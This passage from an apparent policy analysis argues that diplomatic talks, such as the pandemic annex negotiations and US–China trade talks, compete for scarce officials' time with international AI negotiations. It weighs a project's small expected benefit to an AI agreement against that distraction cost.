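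A single negotiation can take weeks of a delegation's time. The working group on the pandemic annex, for example, scheduled meetings for 14–18 September, 5–9 October and 2–13 November 2026, or four weeks out of nine. Large countries can send different people to each meeting. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, note that larger delegations cope better with long and technical talks. Small delegations may try to compensate with outside experts, experienced negotiators and a consistent position. A small country that sends its few specialists to the annex talks may have nobody left for the UN's dialogue on AI.

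Competition for officials' time is a minor problem for Washington and Beijing at the working level, because American and Chinese health officials would not otherwise be negotiating about AI. It matters more at the senior level, where time that Bessent and He Lifeng spend on soybeans leaves less for AI incidents. Talks led by the same officials who handle AI therefore have the best chance of helping AI negotiations, but they also compete with them most directly.

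The project raises the chance of an AI agreement by 1 point only in the 2% of cases where it makes the difference between a treaty and no treaty, but it may take up officials' time in every case. If that distraction lowers the chance of an AI agreement by 0.02 points, it cancels the expected benefit. A project that shortens a negotiation, for example by drafting a compromise, avoids this problem and may free officials for other work. A project that opens a new round of talks among the same senior people would need a much better justification than its possible benefit to AI agreements.
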